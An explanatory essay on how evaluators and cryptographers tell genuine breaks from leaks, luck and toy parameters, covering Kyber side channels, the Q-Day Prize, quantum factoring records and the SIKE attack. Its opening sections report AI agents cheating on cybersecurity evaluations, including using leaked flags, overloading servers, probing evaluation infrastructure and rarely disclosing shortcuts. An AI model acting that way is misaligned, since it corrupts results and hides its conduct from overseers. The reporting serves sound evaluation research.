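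In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a 2025 search for cheating in old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is intended to measure and how its makers implemented it. In at least 0.3 percent of the records from Cybench, a collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, models succeeded by finding the flag or a published walkthrough online. In CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software vulnerabilities, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8 percent of the records. Some of those tasks required the model to make a server unresponsive through a particular vulnerability, but models overloaded the server instead, and the grading program checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

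CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file. Failed attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none ever guessed correctly.

Five more recent models, tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026, also all tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity exercises, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This figure covers attempts, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's count of successes. One exercise was impossible because of a misconfiguration, as in the o1 case, and the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside, which set off a security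 alert. AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results.

Some outside help is legitimate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* accepts using FactorDB, a public database of numbers with known factors, in cryptographic exercises, and a human competitor would look there too. Yet a solver who found the factors of a challenge number in FactorDB could not claim a new factoring method. CAISI's *Background* argues that a result is invalid when the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood about the rules. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) instructs reviewers to treat an exposed answer as a possible violation even if the model ignores it, because the flaw is in the test.

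### Scoring a solution that used a leak

An evaluator who finds such a solution has to decide how to count it, and that decision can greatly change the measured result. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, because no data remained for several of the long tasks. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

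CAISI recommends discarding such runs when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. Discarding runs assumes that the remaining ones are representative, and marking them as failures assumes that the solver would have failed without the leak, which was wrong for eight of the 11 BrowseComp problems. A rerun without the leak shows how the solver actually does, but it takes more resources and somebody has to find the leak first.

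It is much easier to tell a leaked secret from a real solution when the solver reports the leak. If the solver says that a flag was in a configuration file, the evaluator can check the file in a minute, remove the flag and repeat the test. Without that note, the evaluator may record a successful break-in and leave the flag in the file for the next solver. In a test of cryptanalysis, the note could prevent a false report that a cipher has been broken.

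Models seldom volunteer that they cheated. *Truthgate* (2026) describes experiments with impossible programming tasks in which two of Anthropic's models cheated 52 times and never mentioned it when nobody asked for a final report. Asking for a report took little effort and revealed many of the shortcuts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that disclosure varied widely from model to model, and that many partial disclosures used neutral terms such as "compatibility value" without admitting that the code broke its specification. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and called them wrong less than half the time. An admission is therefore useful evidence that a test has a leak, but the absence of one does little to rule a leak out.

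The wording of the task also affects whether a solver cheats. *CheatBench* (2026) notes that an obviously impossible task can leave an agent unsure of what the evaluator expects. Cheating fell sharply when its researchers changed one sentence of a chess task so that it no longer asked the agent to beat the best chess programs. Someone who asks for a forged signature to see whether the solver will admit defeat could likewise state that "I found no way to do this" and "your key file is readable" are acceptable answers.

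### Reading a secret from a chip

Elena Dubrova, Kalle Ngo and Joel Gärtner, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, used a neural network to read secrets from the power consumption of a chip that was running Kyber. Kyber is a method by which two computers agree on a secret key, and NIST chose it in 2022 to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In early 2023 SecurityWeek's *AI Helps Crack NIST-Recommended Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithm* reported that Kyber "has been broken", but the attack relied on measurements of the chip's power consumption.

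A *side-channel attack* uses physical traces of a computation, such as its duration or power consumption, to recover a secret. For example, a basic RSA program computes the signature m^d mod N by going through the binary digits of the private exponent d. It squares an intermediate result at every digit and also multiplies by m wherever the digit is 1. If d is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the extra multiplications occur at the first, second and fourth digits. They use extra power, so a graph of the chip's power consumption can reveal d without any attempt to factor N.

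A common defense, *masking*, splits each secret into random shares. A chip could store the digit 7 as 9 and 8, for instance, whose sum ends in 7. Neither share reveals the secret on its own, so an attacker has to extract both from noisy measurements. The KTH team attacked masked versions of Kyber that it had written itself, with up to six shares. The researchers trained their neural networks on 150,000 measurements for which they already knew the secrets, and used the network for five shares as the starting point for six. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023), a reply to the headlines by a company that had already deployed Kyber, gives these success rates for recovering the key that two computers had agreed on:

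| Shares | Measurements per attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 4 | 78% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 20 | 87% |

Cloudflare did not dispute the study but pointed out that the conditions favored the attacker. The chip ran at only 24 megahertz, and the program contained a step that specialists had known was leaky since 2016. The training also required versions of the program with different numbers of shares, which an attacker is unlikely to find on a commercial device. Schneier (2023), in *Side-Channel Attack against CRYSTALS-Kyber*, likewise objected to calling the algorithm broken. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's work on quantum-resistant cryptography, told IQT News that the study claimed to break only a particular masked implementation and would not affect the standardization of Kyber. NIST later published the standard under the name ML-KEM, and Cloudflare uses it to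 protect network traffic.

The transfer test confirms their view. Kyber's security claim concerns an attacker who has the public key and the messages that the two computers exchange. Without the power measurements, the neural network has no input, so the attack cannot begin. The network had learned how one type of chip uses electricity as it processes ones and zeros, not how to solve the equations with small random errors on which Kyber's security rests.

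But closing this leak is harder than deleting a file, because a new key would be used on the same chip and leak in the same way. According to Cloudflare, even masked implementations always leak to some extent. Manufacturers of smartcards, which thieves can take home and measure, therefore have to assume that an attacker will see the power consumption, and they use studies like this one to decide how much protection to add. Researchers continue to find better attacks of this kind. In simulations with very noisy measurements, *Full Secret Key Recovery of First-order Masked Crystals-Kyber implementation* (Ben El Haj Soulami, Connan and Duquesne, 2026) recovered the long-term private key from another team's masked version of Kyber.

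## A quantum computing prize won on a 15-bit key

A key can be short enough to guess even if it never leaks. On April 24, 2026, Project Eleven, a startup that sells tools for protecting systems against quantum computers, awarded its Q-Day Prize of one bitcoin, then worth about $77,000. Q-Day is when quantum computers become able to break the public-key cryptography now in common use. The winner, Giancarlo Lelli, used a publicly accessible IBM quantum computer to recover a 15-bit elliptic-curve key. The previous public demonstration broke a 6-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Project Eleven announced a 512-fold jump. According to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Quantum Alarm Backfires*, the company linked the result to the security of more than $2.5 trillion in digital assets, including Bitcoin, which uses 256-bit keys.

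Researcher Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's published code with /dev/urandom, the Linux random number source. "It still recovers the key," he wrote on X, according to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*.

### Elliptic-curve keys

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 7 modulo a prime. Bitcoin uses this equation with a 256-bit prime. Modulo 13 it has only six solutions. Mathematicians add an extra element that acts as zero, which makes seven, and a rule for adding any two elements to get a third. Adding the point G = (7, 5) to itself again and again produces all of them:

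| G | 2G | 3G | 4G | 5G | 6G | 7G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 5) | (8, 5) | (11, 8) | (11, 5) | (8, 8) | (7, 8) | zero |

The private key is a secret number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. If d is 5, Q is (8, 8). Calculating Q from d is fast even when d is enormous, because a computer can double G repeatedly and add up the multiples it needs. Finding d from Q is the elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem.

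With seven elements, anyone can look up the answer in the table. For a curve with n elements, the best known methods on ordinary computers take roughly √n steps, according to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026). That is about 2^128 steps for a Bitcoin key. A 15-bit key has at most 32,767 possible values, so finding it takes around 180 steps, which a laptop finishes in well under a millisecond.

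### What the quantum computer is supposed to do

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published quantum algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the key. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. Measuring them returns only one of those values, so the algorithm has to make useful values much more likely than useless ones.

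For an elliptic-curve key, the computer prepares a combination of all pairs of numbers (j, k) and calculates the point jG + kQ for each. Because Q = dG, this point equals (j + dk)G. It stays the same if j falls by d while k rises by 1, so the results form a repeating pattern that depends on the secret d. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform turns this pattern into likely outputs. On a perfect machine, a measurement gives a pair (u, v) for which

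$$v \equiv d\,u \pmod n,$$

and an ordinary computer divides v by u, modulo n, to find d.

In the small example, where n = 7 and d = 5, a perfect machine might return u = 3 and v = 1, because 5 × 3 = 15 leaves remainder 1. Dividing 1 by 3 modulo 7 gives 5. The ordinary computer checks this candidate by calculating 5G and confirming that it equals Q.

If errors scramble the output and the machine returns u = 3 and v = 6 instead, the division gives 2. Since 2G is (8, 5), the program rejects that candidate and moves on to the next sample. Rejecting a wrong output takes almost no work, and a correct guess passes the check regardless of its source. Lelli's program used a variant of the formula, but it also turned each sample into a candidate and kept only one that passed.

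Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, wrote in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (2026) that current quantum computers make about one error per thousand gates (elementary operations). Lelli also recovered a 17-bit key, using a circuit with 111,816 two-qubit gates. At Gidney's error rate, such a circuit has about a 10^−49 chance of running without an error. Some errors do little harm, but after about a hundred, the output is very close to random noise.

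### How often luck succeeds

If each sample gives one random guess among n possible keys, s samples include the right key with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{s}.$$

For a 15-bit key, this reaches one half after 22,712 guesses. Experiments of this kind usually take tens of thousands of samples. The earlier 6-bit demonstration, which Steve Tippeconnic described in *Breaking a 6-Bit Elliptic Curve Key using IBM's 133-Qubit Quantum Computer*, took 16,384, and a later one on a 22-bit key took 35,000. With those numbers of samples, pure luck would succeed as follows:

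| Key | Possible values | 16,384 guesses | 35,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 32,767 | 39% | 66% |
| 17 bits | 65,173 | 22% | 42% |
| 22 bits | 2,098,699 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 256 bits | about 10^77 | about 10^−73 | about 3 × 10^−73 |

Guessing a 256-bit key a billion times per second since the beginning of the universe would give about a 10^−51 chance of success. A 15-bit key is therefore a clear case of toy parameters. Protos quotes Lelli's own notes as acknowledging that with far more samples than possible keys, "random noise alone can recover d with high probability."

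Adam's experiment confirmed the calculation. *Testing Quantum Computing Claims*, a summary of his work, describes a patch that removed 29 lines of Lelli's code and added 30. Adam found that random numbers recovered all the keys Lelli had reported, at rates he could not distinguish statistically from those of the IBM machine. On the 17-bit key, random numbers succeeded in two of five runs, and the quantum computer had succeeded in its only run. Lelli had the burden of showing that the machine contributed, and one success is poor evidence of that when random numbers succeed so often. The machine may still have had a small effect that so few runs could not reveal.

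Tippeconnic's 6-bit result had the same weakness. He found the correct key among the 100 most significant outputs, but 100 random guesses among the 64 possible keys would include the correct one 79 percent of the time.

### A 22-bit key and twenty million guesses

In late April, *ai-quantum-cryptanalysis* (geoAlpine, 2026) claimed that an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had recovered a larger key, of 22 bits, from 35,000 samples on IBM hardware. By the table above, this would happen by luck less than one time in fifty, so the result looks much stronger than Lelli's.

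The table is based on one guess per sample, but the agent's program made many more. GeoAlpine says the program tried about 25 candidates for each measured value. If this applies to both numbers in a sample, each sample yields about 25 × 25 = 625 guesses, and the whole experiment made nearly 22 million guesses at a key with 2.1 million possible values. Chance alone would then produce about ten correct guesses, and the program found 12. An earlier version tried only the measured numbers and their closest neighbors, around 25 combinations per sample. Chance would produce 0.4 correct guesses on average for that version, and it found none.

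This estimate is rough because it treats every combination as an independent guess, but both counts are what one would expect from noise. GeoAlpine did not claim that the quantum computer outperformed an ordinary one, and noted that ordinary software solves a 22-bit key in milliseconds. Feeding random numbers to the agent's program, as Adam did with Lelli's, would show whether the IBM machine contributed anything.

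### Gidney's warning

Project Eleven had invited Gidney to enter the contest in May 2025. He declined because he thought it would measure something irrelevant. Shor's algorithm needs billions of gates to break a real key, and the only known way to run that many is quantum error correction, which combines many unreliable qubits into a few reliable ones. Contestants would have to do without it, and circuits without error correction need very different resources and pose very different difficulties.

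He also thought that small problems were too easy to solve by chance. A month or two earlier he had published an April Fools' paper, *Falling with Style* (2025), in which he "factored" every number up to 255 with a quantum computer and then did it about as quickly with a random number generator. Shor's factoring algorithm starts by picking a random number below the target N. For N = 91, which is 7 × 13, 18 of the 90 possible choices share a factor with N, so a fifth of the time Euclid's algorithm finds a prime factor without the quantum computer. Many of the remaining choices lead to a factor even if the quantum output is random. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, the chance of succeeding in either way is negligible.

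The organizers knew of the joke and promised in their invitation to reject such tricks. Gidney still predicted that the prize would go to "whoever did the best job at obfuscating how they made themselves unavoidably lucky".

Lelli may well have deceived only himself. When Gidney read the winning code, he thought its choice of circuit was odd but found nothing wrong with the construction. He considered this insidious because someone can build a correct circuit, get the expected answer and have no reason to suspect that the answer came from somewhere else. He wrote that competent experimentalists check that something works when it should, and also "check that it breaks when it should break".

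A method that uses a quantum computer to find keys should fail without the quantum computer. If it still works, its success is little evidence of what the machine can do. When chance alone succeeds 66 percent of the time, the machine would have to succeed in eleven runs out of eleven before the probability of doing so by luck fell below one percent. A contest could also use longer keys. With 35,000 samples and one guess per sample, a 35-bit key would reduce the chance of a lucky win to about one in a million, although a laptop would still find the key easily.

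Project Eleven at first defended the award. One of the organizers said that three independent physicists had judged the entries by criteria set in advance, and that Lelli had followed the rules and demonstrated this type of attack on real hardware that anyone could use. Alex Pruden, the chief executive, said the resources needed for such attacks kept falling. Gidney replied that if the rules allowed this entry, the organizers had written the wrong rules. He added that the code would have produced the same result in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed, so the result could not measure progress since then.

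On April 26 Gidney updated his post to say that the organizers had accepted his criticism. According to Bitcoinist, Pruden conceded that small problems were "a very imperfect yardstick for Q-Day" and asked what a better one would be.

### Numbers chosen to be easy to factor

Factoring a larger number rules out luck, but the test may still be unfair. In 2024 researchers in China announced that they had factored ten 2,048-bit RSA numbers with a D-Wave machine. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, repeated this using software for a VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. The VIC-20's processor has no multiply instruction, yet it would need only about 16.5 seconds to factor each number.

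The numbers were easy because the two primes in each were only 2 or 6 apart. If x is the midpoint between the primes and δ is the distance from x to either of them, then

$$N = (x-\delta)(x+\delta) = x^2 - \delta^2,$$

and δ is either 1 or 3. To find out which, the program adds 9 to N and takes the square root:

- If N = 91, then N + 9 is 100, which is exactly 10². So δ is 3 and the primes are 7 and 13.
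- If N = 143, then N + 9 is 152, which is 12² with 8 left over. So δ is 1 and the primes are 11 and 13.

The calculation is the same for numbers with 617 digits. It finds a single unknown bit, which is no help against honestly generated keys.

Earlier records relied on similar tricks. In 2012 an experiment factored 143, and others extended the approach to 56,153 in 2014 and 4,088,459 in 2018. Gutmann and Neuhaus explain that the usual procedure is to find a small number that suits the hardware and then construct longer ones with the same special property. They recommend writing such numbers in binary, where the trick often shows up as long runs of zeros or repeating patterns.

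A different trick simplifies the algorithm instead of the number. Shor's method looks for the *period* of g, the smallest r for which g^r leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. Someone who already knows that 91 is 7 × 13 can choose g = 27, whose period is only 2, since 27² = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1. The greatest common divisor of 27 − 1 and 91 is 13. Finding such a g for a large N is as hard as factoring it, but anyone who starts with the factors can calculate one immediately and design a circuit for it. In 2013 the physicists John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo used this "compiled" form to factor a 20,000-digit number with two qubits, to show how little such records meant.

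Gutmann and Neuhaus say that even the best-known experiments, which factored 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, used compiled circuits. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) does count 15 as the largest number that a quantum computer has factored without cheating. Gutmann and Neuhaus matched both records with a dog that barked three times, since 3 is a factor of both numbers. After Lelli's award, Gutmann offered the same result in *The quantum dog-and-abacus show continues* (2026) for "a tin of dog food and a thrown tennis ball."

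However, their proposal for an honest test is serious. A third party picks random primes of 64 or 128 bits, multiplies them in pairs, gives only the products to the experimenters and discards the primes. The experimenters must factor ten of these products without using an ordinary computer to turn the task into a different one. A random guess at a 64-bit prime has about one chance in 2 × 10^17 of being right. The test thus rules out luck, special structure and prior knowledge of the answer, though the numbers are still far too small for real keys.

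### A method that worked at 48 bits and failed at 80

Some results at small sizes mislead for reasons other than luck or special numbers. In December 2022, Bao Yan and colleagues factored the 48-bit number 261,980,999,226,229 with the help of ten qubits in *Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor*. From this and two smaller examples, of 11 and 26 bits, they extrapolated that 372 qubits would be enough to factor RSA-2048. IBM had announced a 433-qubit processor the month before.

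Their method built on an algorithm by the mathematician Claus Schnorr. Like the number field sieve, it collects relations between small primes and combines them to factor N. It finds each relation by looking for a point close to a given target in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. An ordinary computer finds a fairly close point, and the quantum computer searches for a closer one. This takes one qubit per dimension, and Yan and colleagues assumed that the number of dimensions could grow more slowly than the length of N.

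They acknowledged that it was unclear whether the quantum step gave any speedup. But the extrapolation also required such small lattices to contain enough useful relations, which can be tested without a quantum computer. In 2023 Tanuj Khattar and Noureldin Yosri, of Google, published an implementation in which the quantum step always found the best possible answer, so noisy hardware could not explain a failure. It factored numbers of up to 70 bits, but even with a perfect quantum step it did not find enough relations for random 80-bit numbers.

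A control like Adam's would not have revealed this flaw, because a handful of random guesses would hardly ever factor a 48-bit number. The method worked at 48 bits, but its inventors misjudged how its requirements grow. Algorithms with very different growth rates can all succeed at small sizes. At 48 bits, for example, an algorithm that takes n³ steps for an n-bit number needs 110,592 steps and one that takes 2^(n/3) needs 65,536, so the second looks slightly better. At 2,048 bits, the first needs about 8.6 billion steps and the second needs a number of steps that is 206 digits long.

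Cryptographers often deliberately study weakened versions of a scheme, such as HAWK-256 and seven-round AES, both of which an AI model attacked. But they need a separate argument to apply the results to the full version. For a factoring method, that argument could be a proof of its running time or, failing that, tests on random numbers over a wide range of sizes. Khattar and Yosri found the failure only 32 bits beyond the published example.

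### Measuring progress toward full-size keys

Extrapolating from small sizes can also make quantum computers look harmless. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) describes running the algorithm on current machines as extremely challenging even for tiny numbers. Cloudflare calls it a big mistake to wait for impressive factoring records before replacing RSA and elliptic curves, because even conservative estimates put Q-Day less than three years after quantum computers first beat ordinary ones at factoring. Once error correction works on a large scale, machines may move quickly from trivial numbers to real keys.

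Researchers therefore rely more on progress in error correction and on estimates of what a full-size attack would need. In June 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate for RSA-2048 from about 20 million qubits to under a million through better algorithms, assuming the same type of hardware. For 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, estimate that 20,000 trapped-ion qubits would be enough. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) cites a figure as low as 10,000 for neutral-atom qubits, or about 26,000 to finish within days. Nobody has built such a machine, and all these figures depend on assumptions about error rates and speed.

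*ECDSA.Fail* is one possible answer to Pruden's question about a better yardstick. In this open project, participants improve the circuit for adding points on an elliptic curve, an operation that Shor's attack repeats many times, and receive a score based on the resources the circuit uses. By the paper's cutoff date, they had reduced the score by 86 percent. A random number generator cannot win this contest because participants submit a circuit, not a key that could be guessed.

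## The SIKE challenges and the attack that broke the scheme

A quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm on real keys would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so in 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to propose replacements. One proposal was SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation), a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. In June 2021 Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) offered $5,000 for breaking $IKEp182 and $50,000 for breaking $IKEp217, two small instances of the scheme. The number in each name is the bit length of the prime p that sets the instance's size. SIKEp434, the smallest version submitted to NIST for real use, has a 434-bit prime.

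A well-known kind of search solved $IKEp182 within three months, using almost ten years of processor time. $IKEp217 should have been about 700 times harder, but in July 2022 a program solved it in six minutes on one processor core. The same method broke each full-size version of SIKE in less than a day.

### Isogenies and the extra points

An *isogeny* is a map φ from one elliptic curve to another that preserves addition, so that φ(P + Q) = φ(P) + φ(Q). For example, modulo 11 the formula

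$$(x,\,y)\;\mapsto\;\left(\frac{x^2+1}{x},\;\frac{y\,(x^2-1)}{x^2}\right)$$

turns points on the curve y² = x³ + x into points on the curve y² = x³ + 7x. It sends (5, 3) to (3, 2), and it also sends (9, 10) to (3, 2). Because it merges points in pairs, it has *degree* 2. The point (0, 0), where the formula would divide by zero, goes to the zero element of the new curve. The set of points that an isogeny sends to zero is its *kernel*, and anyone who knows the kernel can calculate the isogeny.

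SIKE uses supersingular curves, a special family with about p/12 members. Each has three isogenies of degree 2 and four of degree 3 to other curves in the family. A secret key is a long walk from curve to curve. In a walk of degree-2 steps, each step after the first has two choices that do not lead straight back, and SIKE also limits the first step to two choices, so a walk of n steps has 2^n possible routes. Steps of degree 3 have three choices each.

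The underlying key exchange, SIDH (Supersingular Isogeny Diffie–Hellman), dates from 2011, when David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed it. Alice takes steps of degree 2 and Bob takes steps of degree 3. Both start from the same public curve E₀, and they want to finish on the same secret curve. If they simply exchanged the curves at the ends of their walks, neither could continue, because Alice's secret directions refer to points on E₀ and make no sense on Bob's curve. SIDH solves this with extra points:

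1. The specification fixes two points P_A and Q_A on E₀ for Alice's use, and two points P_B and Q_B for Bob's.
2. Alice picks a secret number s. The multiples of P_A + sQ_A form the kernel of her isogeny φ_A, which leads to a curve E_A. She publishes E_A together with φ_A(P_B) and φ_A(Q_B).
3. Bob likewise publishes his curve E_B together with φ_B(P_A) and φ_B(Q_A).
4. Alice computes φ_B(P_A) + sφ_B(Q_A). Since isogenies preserve addition, this is φ_B(P_A + sQ_A), the counterpart on E_B of her secret point, and it lets her repeat her walk from there. Bob does the same from E_A. They arrive at the same curve, and a number that identifies it becomes their shared secret.

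An eavesdropper therefore sees more than two curves. The general isogeny problem is to find an isogeny between two given supersingular curves. Breaking SIDH only requires solving a version that also supplies the degree of the secret isogeny and its effect on certain points. Maino, Martindale and colleagues, in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, call this version "supersingular isogeny with torsion" (torsion points are points that become zero when multiplied by some positive whole number). SIKE's security depended on the assumption that this extra information did not help an attacker.

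### Searching from both ends

Udovenko and Vitto, in *Revisiting Meet-in-the-Middle Cryptanalysis of SIDH/SIKE with Application to the $IKEp182 Challenge*, describe how they won the smaller prize. A walk of ten steps has 1,024 possible routes, but an attacker who knows both ends can instead list the 32 curves five steps from the start and the 32 curves five steps back from the end, then look for a curve on both lists. The attacker can work back from the end because every isogeny has a *dual*, an isogeny of the same degree in the opposite direction. This *meet-in-the-middle* search reduces the work for n steps from 2^n to about 2 × 2^(n/2), but requires storing a list.

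Alice's walk in $IKEp182 has 91 steps. Her public key reveals the last two, and a symmetry of the starting curve halves the number of curves to store on that side. This left about 2^44 curves, or 18 trillion, on each list. Udovenko and Vitto kept 64 bits of information about each curve, which took up 256 tebibytes of disk space. Looking up entries one by one on disks would have been too slow, so they sorted both lists and read through them in parallel.

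Since 64 bits are not enough to identify a curve, many entries matched by chance. The expected number of chance matches was 2^44 × 2^44 / 2^64, or 16,777,216, and the search found 16,777,119 matches. The researchers then repeated the walks, keeping full details of only the curves that had matched, until they found the real meeting point and reconstructed Alice's key. The whole computation took less than 9.5 core-years.

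The standard analysis had predicted about 2^45 isogeny computations and as many stored entries, and the attack needed almost exactly that. Costello (2021), who presented the challenges on SIKE's behalf, had said in advance that both offered far less than 64 bits of security. The solution therefore checked a known formula against a real attack. The one minor surprise was that the older method was competitive at this size, because specialists had expected a slower search that uses less memory to be the best realistic attack.

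The same formula gave reassuring results for larger instances. Alice's walk in $IKEp217 has 19 more steps than in $IKEp182, which multiplies the work by 2^9.5. Udovenko and Vitto estimated that breaking it would take 6,900 core-years with 192 pebibytes of storage, or five million core-years with the storage they had used for $IKEp182. They also considered SIKEp377, which is smaller than any version submitted to NIST. Other researchers had suggested it because they thought SIKE's keys were longer than necessary. Even if a $1,000 device could repeat the $IKEp182 attack in a day, a billion dollars' worth of such devices would need 2^71 years to break SIKEp377.

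These estimates were sound for the attack they described, a meet-in-the-middle search. But that search uses only the two curves at the ends of the walk and ignores the public key's information about the extra points. Even a close match between the predicted and actual computation therefore couldn't show whether publishing those points was safe.

### Checking a secret one step at a time

Some researchers had doubted that assumption for years. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that the published points weaken variants of SIDH in which one party's isogeny has a much larger degree than the other's. Later papers extended his attack to more variants, but none of these extensions worked against SIKE's parameters.

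On July 30, 2022, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, published an attack that did. It recovers Bob's walk one step at a time. In SIKEp434 that walk has 137 steps and about 10^65 possible routes, far too many to try. But if an attacker could find out after each step whether it was correct, two tests per step would be enough to choose among three directions, for a total of at most 274. (The attack has to guess the first few steps together, which adds some tests.)

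The test for a guess uses only public information:

1. The attacker takes the guessed steps from E₀ and arrives at a curve E₁. If the guess is right, the rest of Bob's walk is an isogeny ψ from E₁ to E_B, of degree 3^n if n steps remain. Bob's public key then shows where ψ sends two known points P and Q on E₁, which the attacker scales so that 2^m is the smallest power of two that multiplies them to zero.
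2. The attacker constructs an auxiliary isogeny γ from E₁ to some curve C, with degree c = 2^m − 3^n. The degrees of γ and ψ then add up to a power of two. In a toy case with m = 5 and n = 3, c is 32 − 27 = 5.
3. The attacker combines C and E_B into a two-dimensional object whose elements are pairs of points, one from each curve. The pairs (γ(P), ψ(P)) and (γ(Q), ψ(Q)) generate the kernel of an isogeny that starts from this object, and the attacker computes it as a chain of m small steps.
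4. The attacker looks at the object at the end of the chain. If it splits into two elliptic curves again, the guess was right.

Two-dimensional objects of this type rarely split. After a wrong guess, the chain should end in a split object with only negligible probability, about 1/p. To check for a split, the attacker computes a single determinant and sees whether it is zero.

The reason that a right guess leads to a split is a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, long before anyone had proposed SIDH. If ψ exists, one can write down an isogeny that starts from the pair C and E_B and ends at another pair of curves:

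$$F=\begin{pmatrix}\hat\gamma & \hat\psi\\ -\psi' & \gamma'\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hats mark duals, and ψ′ and γ′ are copies of ψ and γ that start from C and E_B and end at a common curve. An isogeny followed by its dual multiplies every point by the degree, so the first row of F turns (γ(P), ψ(P)) into cP + 3^n P = 2^m P, which is zero by the choice of P. In the second row, the two terms cancel because going along γ and then the copy of ψ gives the same result as going along ψ and then the copy of γ. So F has exactly the kernel that the attacker constructed in step 3. A kernel determines where an isogeny ends, so the attacker's chain must also end at a pair of curves.

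### Running times on full-size keys

Castryck and Decru wrote their program for Magma, a commercial algebra system that many cryptographers could not use. Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, describes how he and several collaborators rewrote it for a free system within days and made it faster. He gives these approximate times:

| Instance | Steps in Bob's walk | Original program | SageMath version |
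|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp217 | 67 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | 137 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 159 | 2 hours 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 192 | 8 hours 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 239 | 20 hours 37 minutes | 1–2 hours |

SIKEp434 was supposed to be about as hard to break as the cipher AES with a 128-bit key, and the larger versions harder still.

For $IKEp217, six minutes is about 600 million times less than the 6,900 core-years that Udovenko and Vitto had estimated. No one could have told from the answer alone that it took so little computation, since someone with a huge computing budget could have found the same answer by searching. But Microsoft's rules required entrants to submit a detailed account of their algorithm and computing resources. Castryck and Decru claimed the prize on July 22, eight days before they published the attack.

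The attack's running time also grows much more slowly with key length than that of a search, so longer keys were no defense. From SIKEp434 to SIKEp751, the original program slows down by a factor of about 20, while a meet-in-the-middle search for Alice's key would slow down by a factor of 2^78.

The attack passes the transfer test. One of Castryck and Decru's programs solved the challenge that Microsoft's code had generated, and another generated new random full-size keys and broke those. The attack uses the extra points that every correct implementation has to publish, so it doesn't depend on a programming error or an accidental leak. Anyone could check the result on a laptop. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland prepared a demonstration of the original code for a talk two days after the paper appeared (slides, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, 2022).

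NIST had just moved SIKE into a fourth round of study as an alternative in case other designs failed. Lily Chen, who managed the agency's cryptography group, told FedScoop that SIKE had "needed further study before we would have sufficient confidence" to make it a standard.

### Whether another starting curve would have saved SIKE

A defense against the attack was still possible. Step 2 of the test requires an auxiliary isogeny of degree exactly c. This is easy to construct if c is a product of small primes, since the attacker can compose one low-degree isogeny for each prime. But c is enormous, and most numbers that size have a large prime factor, which makes the isogeny impractical to compute.

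Castryck and Decru avoided this difficulty by using a special property of SIKE's starting curve. The related curve y² = x³ + x has a map to itself that sends (x, y) to (−x, iy), where i is a square root of −1 in SIKE's number system. Applying the map twice gives (x, −y), the negative of the original point, so the map behaves like i. The curve that SIKE used, y² = x³ + 6x² + x, has a similar map that behaves like 2i. Multiplying a point by u and adding v times its image under this second map gives an isogeny of degree u² + 4v². The attacker therefore needs to write c in this form, as in 5 = 1² + 4 × 1². If c can't be written this way, a different choice of m and n will soon give a value that can.

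An *endomorphism* is an isogeny from a curve to itself. Every curve has endomorphisms that multiply points by whole numbers, but it is unusual for a curve to have extra ones that are easy to compute, like 2i. One could therefore argue that SIKE's designers had merely chosen an unfortunate starting curve. Costello had already suggested in 2021 that SIKE could switch to a random one if attacks through the published points ever came close to succeeding.

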